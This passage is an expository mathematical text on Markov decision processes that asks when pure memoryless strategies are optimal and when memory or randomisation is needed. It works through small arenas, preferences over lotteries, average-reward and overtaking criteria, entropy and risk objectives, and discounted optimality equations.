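# When pure memoryless strategies are enough in one-player stochastic arenas, and when memory is needed

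## The arena, the strategies and the question

A Markov decision process models someone making repeated decisions in a partly random environment. At each step, the decision-maker, or player, sees which of finitely many states the process is in and picks an action. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, count Markov decision processes among the most frequently used models of dynamic decision making. Computer scientists who study games on graphs call the same object a one-player stochastic arena, or a "1½-player game", where chance counts as the half player.

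A player in such an arena may use the entire history to choose each move, and may also choose at random. For many goals, a table that lists one action per state does as well as any other strategy. For other goals, every such table does worse than some strategy that uses memory or randomness. In *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes*, Gimbert finds it surprising that a table is enough for discounted sums of rewards, long-run averages, the highest reward seen infinitely often, and the parity conditions that encode logical specifications, since these payoffs measure such different things. The problem is to tell which case holds for a given goal.

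### The arena

A finite one-player stochastic arena consists of

- a finite set $S$ of states;
- for each state $s$, a finite non-empty set $A(s)$ of actions;
- for each state $s$ and action $a$ in $A(s)$, a probability distribution over next states, where $\delta(s,a,t)$ is the probability of landing in $t$;
- for each such pair, a colour $\mathrm{col}(s,a)$.

Colours represent what matters to the player, and may be numbers (rewards), integers that rank events by importance (priorities), or letters with no numerical meaning. *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games* (Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues, 2021) assigns a colour to each state-action pair, as above. Gimbert lets the colour depend on the next state too, so readers comparing papers have to check which convention each one uses.

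A play is an infinite run $s_0a_1s_1a_2s_2\ldots$ in which every step has positive probability. A history is a finite prefix of a play, ending in a state. Each play produces an infinite sequence of colours, and the player's preferences depend only on that sequence.

An arena with three states can illustrate most of the definitions. It adds one element of chance to an example from *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025). At the centre the player chooses left or right, and both actions have the neutral colour $c$. Going right always leads to the right-hand state, while going left leads to the left-hand state with probability 9/10 and otherwise leaves the player at the centre. Each side state has a single action, which leads back to the centre and has colour $a$ in the left-hand state and colour $b$ in the right-hand state. The player wants to see both $a$ and $b$ infinitely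 often.

### Four kinds of strategy

A strategy is a function $\sigma$ that assigns to every history a probability distribution over the actions available in its last state. The strategy is pure if it always puts probability one on a single action, and randomised otherwise. It is memoryless if it assigns the same distribution to any two histories that end in the same state. A pure memoryless strategy is therefore a choice of one action per state. Gimbert calls such a strategy "positional"; other authors call it "deterministic stationary".

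In the three-state arena only the centre offers a choice, so a rule for the centre is a complete strategy.

| Kind of strategy | Rule at the centre | Probability of seeing $a$ and $b$ infinitely often |
|---|---|---|
| Pure, memoryless | Always go left | 0 |
| Randomised, memoryless | Toss a fair coin on every visit | 1 |
| Pure, with memory | Go left if the last letter other than $c$ was $b$, otherwise right | 1 |
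| Randomised, with memory | On the $n$-th visit go left with probability $1/n$, otherwise right | 1 |

The only two pure memoryless strategies are always going left and always going right, and each misses one letter. Tossing a coin works because every visit to the centre gives a new chance of either letter. The pure strategy with memory needs one bit, to store the last letter seen. It is therefore a finite-memory strategy, meaning that its choice depends on the current state and on the state of a finite automaton that reads the play.

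The strategy in the last row depends on the number of visits so far, and a finite automaton cannot keep an unbounded count. The player goes left less and less often, but still infinitely often with probability 1, because $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \ldots$ diverges. If $1/n^2$ replaced $1/n$, the sum would converge, the player would go left only finitely often with probability 1, and the strategy would fail. To be optimal, a pure memoryless strategy must do at least as well as every other strategy, including ones like this.

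### The distribution that a strategy induces

Once the strategy and the starting state are fixed, only chance is left. The probability that the play begins with the history $s_0a_1s_1\ldots a_ns_n$ is a product with two factors per step, one from the strategy and one from the arena:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\sigma(s_0a_1\ldots s_{j-1})(a_j)\cdot\delta(s_{j-1},a_j,s_j).$$

Suppose the player tosses the fair coin. The history that goes from the centre to the left-hand state, back, and then to the right-hand state has probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot1\cdot1\cdot\tfrac12\cdot1 = 9/40$. By a theorem of Ionescu Tulcea, exactly one probability distribution over infinite plays agrees with the products computed this way for all histories. Replacing each play by its colours gives a distribution over colour sequences. The player ranks these distributions, so two strategies that induce the same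 one are equally good.

### Value and optimal strategies

In most applications the player has a payoff function $f$, which assigns a real number to each colour sequence, and wants its expected value to be as large as possible. A winning condition is the special case in which $f$ is 1 on the sequences the player wants and 0 on the rest, so that the expected value is the probability of winning. (Some preferences fit no payoff function, such as the wish to see a certain colour with probability exactly one half.) The value of a state $s$ is

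$$\mathrm{val}(s)=\sup_{\sigma}\ \mathbb{E}^{\sigma}_{s}[f],$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all strategies, randomised ones with unlimited memory included. A strategy is optimal if its expected payoff equals $\mathrm{val}(s)$ from every state $s$. In the three-state arena the value is 1 everywhere, three of the strategies in the table are optimal, and the pure memoryless one has expected payoff 0.

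A supremum need not be a maximum. Suppose a player can stop at any stage $n$ for a payoff of $1-1/n$, and gets 0 for never stopping. The value is 1, but no strategy attains it, because stopping later always gives a higher payoff.

Flesch and colleagues found the same failure under an evaluation that looks much more like an ordinary average. Their arena has three states and deterministic transitions. At every odd stage, the player chooses either a reward of 1 now and 0 at the next stage, or 0 now and 1 at the next. Half the weight of the evaluation is spread evenly over the odd stages. The other half lies on the even stages, and for every $n$ the multiples of $2^n$ carry all of it. A player who takes the late reward only at multiples of $2^n$ collects the whole second half and loses only a little of the first, for a payoff of $1-1/2^n$. These payoffs approach 1 as $n$ grows, but Flesch and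 colleagues prove that no strategy, pure or randomised, reaches 1.

Some arenas have an optimal pure strategy but no optimal memoryless one, even if randomisation is allowed. The optimality of a memoryless strategy therefore needs its own proof, even when an optimal strategy is known to exist.

### What "suffice" means

To say that pure memoryless strategies suffice in an arena, for a payoff function $f$, is to say that

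$$\exists\,\sigma\ \text{pure memoryless}\quad \forall s\in S\quad \forall\tau:\qquad \mathbb{E}^{\tau}_{s}[f]\le\mathbb{E}^{\sigma}_{s}[f],$$

with $\tau$ ranging over all strategies.

The order of the quantifiers matters because the same $\sigma$ has to be optimal from every starting state. Suppose two starting states each lead in one move to a common state, with colour $x$ from the first and colour $y$ from the second. At the common state the player repeatedly chooses between a loop coloured $x$ and a loop coloured $y$, and wins if the whole play has a single colour. Always choosing $x$ wins from the first starting state, and always choosing $y$ wins from the second. Each starting state therefore has an optimal pure memoryless strategy, but no such strategy is optimal from both, so the arena counts as one where pure memoryless strategies are not enough. A player who remembers the first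 colour can win from either starting state by repeating it.

Because of the quantifier over $\tau$, a strategy does not count as optimal merely for being the best pure memoryless one. In the three-state arena, always going left is the best that any pure memoryless strategy can do, but only because the alternative is equally bad.

Randomisation is the easier of $\tau$'s two freedoms to remove. *Randomized Strategies are Useless in Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for any payoff function, restricting the player to pure strategies does not change the value. For winning conditions, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010) prove in *Randomness for Free* the stronger result that, for any starting state and any randomised strategy, some pure strategy wins with at least the same probability.

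Their idea is to make all the coin tosses in advance. Suppose for simplicity that every choice is between two actions, 0 and 1. Draw numbers $x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots$ independently and uniformly from the interval $[0,1]$. After a history $h$ of $n$ moves, play 0 if $x_n$ is at most the probability that $\sigma$ gives to 0 after $h$, and play 1 otherwise. Each fixed sequence $x$ yields a pure strategy $\sigma_x$, and for a winning condition $W$

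$$\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}_{s}(W)=\int \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma_x}_{s}(W)\,d\nu(x),$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of the draws. An average cannot exceed every one of the numbers it averages, so at least one $\sigma_x$ does as well as $\sigma$. The catch is that $\sigma_x$ has to know how many moves have gone by. In the three-state arena almost every fixed sequence of coin results wins with probability 1, but the player needs memory to follow it. The argument gets rid of dice and says nothing against memory, which is why memory is the harder half of the question.

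So far the arena has been fixed. Most theorems concern the stronger claim that pure memoryless strategies suffice in every finite arena with colours from a given set, though the strategy may differ between arenas. Gimbert calls a payoff function positional when it has this property. Gimbert and Zielonka (2018) point out in *Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences* that the existence of optimal pure memoryless strategies depends in general on both the arena and the payoff, but that for some payoffs they exist in every arena.

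A goal that needs memory in one arena can be achieved without it in another. If the left-hand state of the three-state arena led to the right-hand state instead of back to the centre, always going left would produce $a$ and $b$ in turn for ever. Success in one arena therefore does not show that memoryless strategies are enough for the goal in general, but a single counterexample refutes that claim, so small counterexamples are worth looking for.

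### Why so simple a strategy is worth having

An arena has $\prod_{s\in S}|A(s)|$ pure memoryless strategies. The three-state arena has 2. An arena with ten states and three actions in each has 59,049, which a computer can enumerate almost instantly. Even the three-state arena has uncountably many pure strategies with unlimited memory.

If pure memoryless strategies suffice, the supremum in the definition of the value becomes a maximum over finitely many strategies. An optimal strategy therefore exists, and, as Gimbert and Zielonka note, it often follows directly that the value is computable. Large arenas have too many pure memoryless strategies to try them all (a hundred states with two actions each give about $10^{30}$), but Gimbert describes the existence of optimal ones as the key to several polynomial-time algorithms that avoid this enumeration.

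Pure memoryless strategies are also easier to check. Fixing one turns the arena into a Markov chain with no more states than before. For discounted rewards, the strategy's payoffs from each starting state are then the unique solution of $|S|$ linear equations, a fact that *The Value Functions of Markov Decision Processes* (2015) relies on.

Randour writes for people who build controllers, who generally agree that simple strategies are easier to conceive, cheaper to produce and maintain, and easier to explain. He doubts, though, that "memoryless" always means simple. On a square grid with coordinates from $-d$ to $d$, a strategy for reaching the origin needs $(2d+1)^2$ entries when written as a table, while a small decision tree that tests the signs of the coordinates does the same job on a grid of any size. The definition of "memoryless" doesn't account for how hard a strategy is to describe,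 which can vary a great deal.

### The player must see the current state

All of this assumes that the player knows which state the process is in. Without that assumption, memory can help even when the preference is well behaved. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan give an example in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* with two states that look the same to the player. Action A is right in one state and action B is right in the other. The right action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the player to the other state; the wrong one gives $-R$ and leaves the state unchanged. The player maximises the discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$.

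Let $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. A pure memoryless player who cannot tell the states apart must always take the same action. At best, the first action is right and all later ones are wrong, for a total of $1-9=-8$. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives an expected reward of 0 at each step, and so 0 in total. Alternating between A and B takes one bit of memory and is wrong at most once, on the first move, so it earns at least $-1+9=8$. A player who sees the state earns 10 with a pure memoryless strategy. The preference is the same in every case, so memory is needed only because the player cannot see the state.

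When the state is hidden, there may also be no strategy that is optimal for all discount factors close to 1. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, recall Blackwell's theorem that a single pure memoryless strategy has this property in every finite arena with full observation. They then give an example with two states and two actions in which the player cannot observe the state. In the starting state, both actions pay 0, and one of them moves the player to the second state with probability one half. The player never leaves the second state, where the action used to move pays 0 and the other pays 1. A player who could see the state would try to move until it worked and then switch actions. Without seeing it, the player can always become more certain of having moved by trying once more, but loses one stage's reward if the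 move has already happened, and no strategy is optimal for all discount factors near 1.

The standard solution is to treat the player's belief, the probability of each state given everything observed so far, as a new state. The player always knows this belief, but, as *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) points out, the resulting process has infinitely many states, and theorems about finite arenas do not automatically apply to it.

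### From a preference to an answer

With full observation and a finite arena, the first step is to state exactly what the player ranks, including how the ranking treats chance, because two goals that agree on single plays can disagree on lotteries over plays. The next step is to try the tests that are quick to apply. Discounted and total rewards require an argument from optimality equations, which relate the value of each state to the values of its successors. For long-run payoffs, Gimbert proved that a pure memoryless optimal strategy exists if the payoff is both prefix-independent (a finite beginning never matters) and submixing (interleaving two sequences never gives a higher payoff than the better of the two).

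If no quick test applies, the next step is to look for a small arena in which every pure memoryless strategy fails. It makes sense to start without chance, where plays are easy to follow, and add it afterwards, since Bouyer and colleagues discuss goals for which pure memoryless strategies suffice in every arena without chance but not in every arena with it. If neither a proof nor a counterexample turns up, an exact test uses two conditions, monotony and selectivity. Monotony concerns how the player ranks continuations after different histories, and selectivity concerns whether switching between recurring options can ever beat sticking to one. If the preference passes, the remaining task is to compute the optimal strategy and verify it. If it fails, the remaining question is how much memory the player needs and whether random choices can replace some of it.

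## Stating the preference: what is ranked, and how the ranking treats chance

In an arena without chance, a pure strategy produces one colour sequence from each starting state, so a ranking of sequences is enough to compare pure strategies. If the arena involves chance or the strategy makes random choices, the result is a lottery over sequences. The player must then also rank lotteries, and a ranking of single sequences does not determine how.

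*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) describes a file server that gives a user 2000 kB/s with probability 20% and 20 kB/s otherwise. The expected speed is 416 kB/s, which is a reasonable measure for an administrator who serves many users. A single user may care more about the probability of getting at least 1500 kB/s, which is 20%. Suppose another server always delivers 400 kB/s. Someone who ranks lotteries by expected speed prefers the unreliable server, while someone who ranks them by median speed prefers the steady one, because the unreliable server's median is 20 kB/s. Both people prefer a faster speed to a slower one, so their disagreement is only about how to rank lotteries.

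Either part of a preference can create a need for memory or randomisation. In the three-state arena, where the player wants to see both $a$ and $b$ infinitely often, the need comes from which sequences count as good. When a player wants to see a colour with probability exactly one half, the need comes from how lotteries are ranked.

### Three forms of preference

Let $\mu$ and $\mu'$ be distributions over colour sequences. A player with payoff function $f$ finds $\mu'$ at least as good as $\mu$ when $\int f\,d\mu\le\int f\,d\mu'$. For a winning condition $W$, this reduces to $\mu(W)\le\mu'(W)$.

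The most general form of preference is a preorder $\sqsubseteq$ on distributions, where $\mu\sqsubseteq\mu'$ means that $\mu'$ is at least as good as $\mu$. A preorder is reflexive ($\mu\sqsubseteq\mu$) and transitive (if $\mu\sqsubseteq\mu'$ and $\mu'\sqsubseteq\mu''$, then $\mu\sqsubseteq\mu''$). It is total if the player can compare any two distributions. Bouyer and colleagues assume a total preorder, while Gimbert and Zielonka allow incomparable distributions. A preorder does not measure how much better one distribution is than another, but optimality does not depend on that. An optimal strategy is defined as before, with $\sqsubseteq$ in place of the comparison of expected payoffs.

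### When mixing is useless

Suppose several histories lead to the same state. Seen from the start, the player's lottery is a mixture of the lotteries that follow each history, weighted by the probabilities of the histories. To reason about one state at a time, we would like to improve what follows one history and conclude that the whole lottery has not become worse. Bouyer and colleagues call the condition that allows this "mixing is useless". For all positive weights $\lambda_i$ that sum to 1, finitely or countably many,

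$$\mu_i\sqsubseteq\mu'_i\ \text{ for every } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sum_i\lambda_i\mu_i\ \sqsubseteq\ \sum_i\lambda_i\mu'_i .$$

Every expected payoff satisfies it, because the expectation of a mixture is the mixture of the expectations:

$$\int f\,d\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\mu_i\Big)=\sum_i\lambda_i\int f\,d\mu_i .$$

If no term on the right goes down, neither does the sum.

The condition is closely related to the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, separate two versions of that axiom for lotteries over finitely many outcomes. Under the weaker version, "consistency", if lottery $B$ is at least as good as lottery $A$, then it stays at least as good when the player mixes each with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Applying consistency repeatedly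 gives "mixing is useless" for finite mixtures. The stronger version, "convexity", also requires the converse, that if the mixture with $B$ is at least as good as the mixture with $A$, then $B$ is at least as good as $A$.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses the stronger version. It says that a preference is a ranking by expected utility exactly when it is a total preorder, convex, and continuous, meaning that if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$. Mixing can therefore be useless even when no payoff function represents the preference. Colaço Carr and colleagues give two such preferences.

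- A player regards some event as an unacceptable risk. The player always prefers a lower probability of the event, and looks at expected utility only when that probability is zero. Take two safe lotteries with different utilities and mix a little of the same risk into both. The player no longer cares which one it is, so convexity fails, although consistency holds.
- A player ranks lotteries by the expectation of $u_1$ and uses the expectation of $u_2$ only to break ties. This preference is convex, but the continuity condition fails.

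With a finite horizon, a total and consistent preorder guarantees an optimal pure strategy. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove this by working backwards. After each history, the player has finitely many actions, so totality ensures that one is best. Consistency ensures that replacing each continuation with the best one never makes an earlier lottery worse. The resulting strategy may depend on the entire history. But if the player sees the state, an optimal pure strategy can use only the current state and the time, provided that the preference depends only on how often each state-action pair occurs (with fixed weights for different times) and that the ranking of these frequencies is itself total and consistent.

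Another of their examples shows that totality alone is too weak. A player chooses between actions 0 and 1 twice, and sees the result of a fair coin flip after each choice. If a lottery consists entirely of plays that begin with action 0 followed by heads, the player wants action 1 to occur as often as possible. For any other lottery, the player wants it to occur as rarely as possible. The player cannot guarantee heads at the start, so the best initial plan never uses action 1. But if the player chooses 0 and sees heads, action 1 becomes the better choice. Colaço Carr and colleagues call a strategy optimal only if it is best after every possible history, and no strategy in this example meets that requirement. The plan that never uses action 1 is optimal under the weaker requirement of being best from the start.

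### Seeing a colour with probability exactly one half

Bouyer and colleagues give the example of a player who wants colour $c$ to appear with probability exactly $1/2$. This player considers all distributions that achieve this equally good and all others equally bad.

A fair mixture of a lottery that never shows $c$ and one that always does shows $c$ with probability $1/2$, as the player wants. Suppose the first lottery is replaced by one that shows $c$ with probability $1/2$. The new lottery is better than the old one by itself, but the mixture is now worse, because it shows $c$ with probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot1=\tfrac34$.

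Randomisation can be necessary even when the player makes only one choice. Suppose the player chooses once between a loop coloured $c$ and a loop coloured $d$. Every pure strategy produces $c$ with probability 0 or 1, while a fair coin toss produces it with probability $1/2$. The theorem that randomisation is useless concerns payoff functions, so it does not apply here.

With memory, the player can sometimes use the arena's randomness instead of tossing a coin. Suppose that chance sends the player through state $u$ or state $v$, with equal probability, before the choice. A pure strategy that picks $c$ after $u$ and $d$ after $v$ then shows $c$ with probability $1/2$. This works only if play starts before $u$ and $v$. A player who starts at the choice itself still has to toss a coin.

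### Two readings of "average reward"

Let $A_n$ be the average of the first $n$ rewards. *Lecture Notes on Partially Known MDPs* and *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* define average reward differently. In *Lecture Notes on Partially Known MDPs* (2021) it is the expected limit of averages, $\mathbb{E}[\liminf A_n]$, where the lower limit covers plays whose averages never settle. In *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) it is the limit of expected averages, $\lim\mathbb{E}[A_n]$. Gimbert and Zielonka treat the two orders of limit and expectation as separate preferences, using upper limits in both. For bounded rewards, Fatou's lemma gives

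$$\mathbb{E}[\liminf A_n]\le\liminf\mathbb{E}[A_n]\le\limsup\mathbb{E}[A_n]\le\mathbb{E}[\limsup A_n].$$

The gaps can be large, even in an arena with one state and two loops, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The player tosses a fair coin once and then alternates between the loops in blocks, with the $k$-th block lasting $k!$ steps. The first block gives reward 1 after heads and reward 0 after tails. Later blocks are so much longer than everything before them that, on every play, the average reward keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1. The expected reward at each step is still $1/2$, because heads and tails always give opposite rewards.

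| Strategy | $\mathbb{E}[\liminf A_n]$ | $\lim\mathbb{E}[A_n]$ | $\mathbb{E}[\limsup A_n]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, then alternating blocks | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Always take the loop that pays 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The choice of definition makes no difference to the best pure memoryless strategy, however. Such a strategy turns a finite arena into a finite Markov chain, where the averages converge with probability 1, so all four quantities in the inequality are equal. Now take a pure memoryless strategy $\sigma$ that is optimal for $\mathbb{E}[\limsup A_n]$; as Gimbert and Zielonka recall, one exists in every finite arena. However we measure another strategy's average, the result is at most its $\mathbb{E}[\limsup A_n]$, which is at most that of $\sigma$. Hence $\sigma$ is optimal under all four definitions. (This holds for a single reward; with several averages to maximise at once, Brázdil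 and colleagues show that a player may need both memory and dice.)

Pure memoryless strategies can also suffice when mixing is not useless, as they do for the upper limit of expected averages. Let $w$ be the reward sequence that follows heads and $\bar w$ the one that follows tails. Each has upper limit 1, so they are equally good. A lottery that gives $w$ in both halves is worth 1. If $\bar w$ replaces $w$ in one half, the expected average is always close to $1/2$, and so is the lottery's value. A violation of the mixing condition is therefore a reason to look for a counterexample, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

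### Overtaking

A long-run average ignores any finite stretch of time. A player who also cares about early rewards can compare running totals instead. Under the overtaking criterion, one strategy is at least as good as another if, from some step on, its expected total reward is never lower. Gimbert and Zielonka point out that this preference is not total, meaning that some strategies cannot be compared. For example, if a player must choose permanently between a cycle that gives rewards 0, 1, 1, 0 and one that gives 1, 0, 0, 1, the criterion ranks neither above the other, because each running total is repeatedly ahead of the other.

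| Running total after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Cycle 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The two cycles keep overtaking each other, so they are incomparable and no strategy is at least as good as all the others. Choosing by coin toss doesn't help, because it only makes the swings in the difference smaller. Memory doesn't help either, since the player chooses only once.

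*An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) adapts a similar example from Denardo and Miller, in which the choice is between the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and $c$, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The difference between the running totals alternates between $2-c$ and $-c$, so no strategy is optimal under the overtaking criterion when $0<c<2$. Under the average-reward criterion, both choices are optimal for every $c$, however large. Jonsson concludes that the average-reward criterion is not selective enough and the overtaking criterion is too selective.

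A compromise, called average overtaking, is to average the differences between the running totals, which gives $1-c$ here. Under this criterion, the player should choose 2, 0, 2, 0, … exactly when $c\le1$, and the cycles 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 1 are equally good. Every finite arena has a pure memoryless strategy that is optimal for average overtaking.

Jonsson also shows that the compromise is hard to avoid. He considers preferences over sequences of expected rewards that satisfy five axioms:

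- A higher reward at any date, with no lower reward at another, is an improvement.
- Swapping the rewards of two dates makes no difference.
- A sequence is at least as good as another if it is strictly better whenever the player cuts both off at the same, sufficiently late date.
- Delaying two sequences by one step, with the same new first reward, leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Adding the same sequence of rewards to both leaves their ranking unchanged.

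If a pure memoryless strategy is at least as good as all other pure memoryless strategies under such a preference, it is also at least as good as all of them under average overtaking.

A player could also use a weaker definition, under which a strategy is optimal if no other strategy strictly overtakes it. Both cycles would then be optimal. Jonsson says this definition is common in work on economic growth, so a claim that an overtaking-optimal strategy exists may depend on which definition the writer uses.

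### Keeping the state distribution concentrated

In a model of drug absorption, each molecule moves at random between parts of the body, but what a doctor can measure is the share of molecules in each part. That share corresponds to the probability distribution over states at a given time. Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, study a player who wants this distribution to stay concentrated. If $p_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at time $t$, its entropy is

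$$H(p_t)=-\sum_{s}p_t(s)\ln p_t(s),$$

which is 0 when the state is certain and $\ln|S|$ when all states are equally likely. The player wants the highest entropy reached after a warm-up period to be as low as possible. If each colour names a state, this is a preference over distributions of colour sequences.

Mixing can help by raising entropy. A play that stays in state $x$ forever and a play that stays in state $y$ forever both have entropy 0, but a fair lottery between them has entropy $\ln 2$ at every step.

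Akshay and colleagues give a small arena with a choice between actions $a$ and $b$. Every memoryless strategy in this arena, including randomised ones, lets the entropy reach at least 0.77 at some step. Alternating between $a$ and $b$ keeps the entropy at or below 0.73, and requires one bit of memory to record whether the time is odd or even.

Randomisation can help too. In another of their arenas, one action spreads the probability evenly over five states at step 1, and the other does so at step 2, so either deterministic choice gives an entropy of $\ln5\approx1.61$. Choosing between them with a fair coin spreads only half of the probability at either step, which lowers the entropy to $\tfrac12\ln5+\ln2\approx1.50$.

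The player needs to know more than the current state, but the current distribution $p_t$ is enough. Akshay and colleagues show that if some strategy keeps the entropy below a given threshold, so does one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state and $p_t$. The player can compute $p_t$ from the starting distribution and the choices made so far, without any observations. Such a strategy can copy the action probabilities of a successful strategy until some distribution recurs, and then repeat the same loop. If no distribution ever recurs, this may take infinite memory, because the player has to keep track of infinitely many distributions. Unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the lowest achievable entropy to within an arbitrarily small constant.

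### Variance, quantiles and risk measures

A cautious player may want the total reward to vary as little as possible. Suppose the player first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1 in a state that is the same in both cases. By choosing the opposite of the first reward, the player always ends with a total of 1, so the variance is 0. A pure memoryless strategy adds the same amount in both cases, which leaves a variance of $1/4$, and choosing by coin toss instead increases the variance. The player therefore needs to remember the first reward.

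Quantiles such as the median cause a different problem, because the best action in a state can depend on where the play began. Suppose a player in state $t$ chooses between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The sure reward has the higher median, 1 against 0. Now suppose the player starts one step earlier, in a state where the process pays 10 and ends with probability 0.4, and otherwise moves to $t$. Choosing the sure reward in $t$ still gives a median of 1, but choosing the gamble gives 10 with probability $0.4+0.6\cdot0.4=0.64$, so the median is 10. No pure memoryless strategy is therefore optimal from both starting states.

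A player who maximises an expected payoff gains nothing from mixing but may still need memory. Suppose the payoff is the square root of the total reward, a standard way to model aversion to risk. The player first receives 0 or 100 at random, then chooses between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. After receiving 0, the sure reward is better, since $\sqrt4=2$ and $\tfrac12\sqrt{10}\approx1.58$. After receiving 100, the gamble is better, since it gives $\tfrac12(\sqrt{100}+\sqrt{110})\approx10.24$ and the sure reward gives $\sqrt{104}\approx10.20$. The player is less averse to the gamble when richer, so the right choice depends on past rewards. The probability that a discounted sum is non-negative is another expected payoff that requires memory.

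Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, identify which criteria backward induction can optimise in every arena with a finite horizon and no discounting. They prove that any such criterion must have two properties. Under independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never reverses a strict preference between them. Under translation, adding the same amount to both never reverses it either. The median fails independence, and the expected square root fails translation. Among criteria that vary continuously with the distribution of the total reward $Z$, the only ones that backward induction can optimise are the mean and the exponential utility

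$$\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda Z}\big],$$

up to a rescaling that leaves the ranking unchanged. Exponential utility works because past rewards $x$ factor out, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda(x+Z)}]=e^{\lambda x}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda Z}]$, and so do not affect the next choice. The result rules out conditional value at risk, a common risk measure that averages the total reward over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases.

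Exponential utility loses even this advantage under discounting. After $h$ steps, the future return counts only $\gamma^h$ as much, so the player effectively has the risk parameter $\lambda\gamma^h$ instead of $\lambda$. The best action in a state can then depend on $h$, and Marthe and colleagues note that the optimal strategy is in general no longer stationary.

Computing a criterion for a fixed strategy is easier than finding a strategy that optimises it. For example, the variance of the total reward follows from its first two moments, and backward recursion can compute both together. But to choose between actions, the player needs a single number for each continuation, and the variance of the future reward does not determine how that reward will combine with past rewards.

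For many of these criteria, the player can avoid the problem by treating past rewards as part of the state. Marthe and colleagues describe earlier work by Bäuerle, Ott and Rieder that does this for conditional value at risk and expected utilities by adding a coordinate for the reward collected so far. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) applies the same idea to a wider class of criteria, using a statistic called "stock". Strategies based only on the state and the stock are optimal for many criteria for which the state alone is not enough. But the stock is itself a form of memory, and over an unlimited horizon a running total can take infinitely many values, more than any finite automaton can store.

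## Discounted, total and finite-horizon rewards: the argument from optimality equations

A player who maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards does not need to remember past rewards. If the player earns $x$ in the first $n$ steps, the final payoff is $x$ plus $d^n$ times the discounted reward from then on, where $d<1$ is the discount factor (written $\gamma$ in the earlier examples). Neither $x$ nor $d^n$ affects which continuation is best. An action that is best in a state at one visit should therefore be best at every visit, and a short argument proves this.

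This arena can be solved by hand. In state $s$ the player chooses between "stay", which gives reward 1 and returns to $s$, and "go", which gives reward 0 and leads to state $u$ or back to $s$ with probability $1/2$ each. Once in $u$, the player receives reward 3 at every step forever.

Starting in $u$ is worth $3/(1-d)$, and always staying in $s$ is worth $1/(1-d)$. If $G$ is the worth of always going, then

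$$G=d\left(\tfrac12G+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{3}{1-d}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad G=\frac{3d}{(2-d)(1-d)}.$$

Going is better than staying when $3d>2-d$, that is, when $d>1/2$. At $d=0.4$ staying earns 1.67 and going earns 1.25, while at $d=0.9$ staying earns 10 and going earns 24.5. But this compares only two strategies, and the player could also stay for a while before going, or choose each move by tossing a coin whose bias depends on the whole history.

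### The optimality equation has one solution

Let $r(z,a)$ be the reward for action $a$ in state $z$. If $w(z)$ is the best payoff available from $z$, we expect it to satisfy

$$w(z)=\max_{a\in A(z)}\Big(r(z,a)+d\sum_{z'}\delta(z,a,z')\,w(z')\Big),$$

because after the first move the player can do no better than the best payoff from the next state, one step later. In the arena above, the equation becomes $w(u)=3+d\,w(u)$ and $w(s)=\max\big(1+d\,w(s),\ \tfrac d2w(s)+\tfrac d2w(u)\big)$.

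Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, first proves that the equation has exactly one solution, and only then that the solution is the value. Write $\Psi x$ for the right-hand side with an arbitrary vector $x$ in place of $w$, and $\|x-y\|$ for the largest difference between $x$ and $y$ in any state. Raising entries of $x$ never lowers an entry of $\Psi x$, and adding a constant $c$ to every entry of $x$ adds exactly $dc$ to every entry of $\Psi x$. Now take $c=\|x-y\|$. Since $x\le y+c$ in every state, $\Psi x\le\Psi y+dc$, and the same holds with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. Hence

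$$\|\Psi x-\Psi y\|\le d\,\|x-y\|.$$

A contraction is a map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly to any starting vector gives a sequence that converges to that point.

If the iteration starts from the zero vector, the $n$-th iterate is the best discounted reward when only the first $n$ steps count. It differs from $w$ by at most $d^n\|w\|$. At $d=0.9$ the iterates for $s$ begin 1, 1.9, 3.42 and rise towards 24.5. Staying attains the maximum in the first two, and going attains it from the third on.

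### Picking a maximising action in each state

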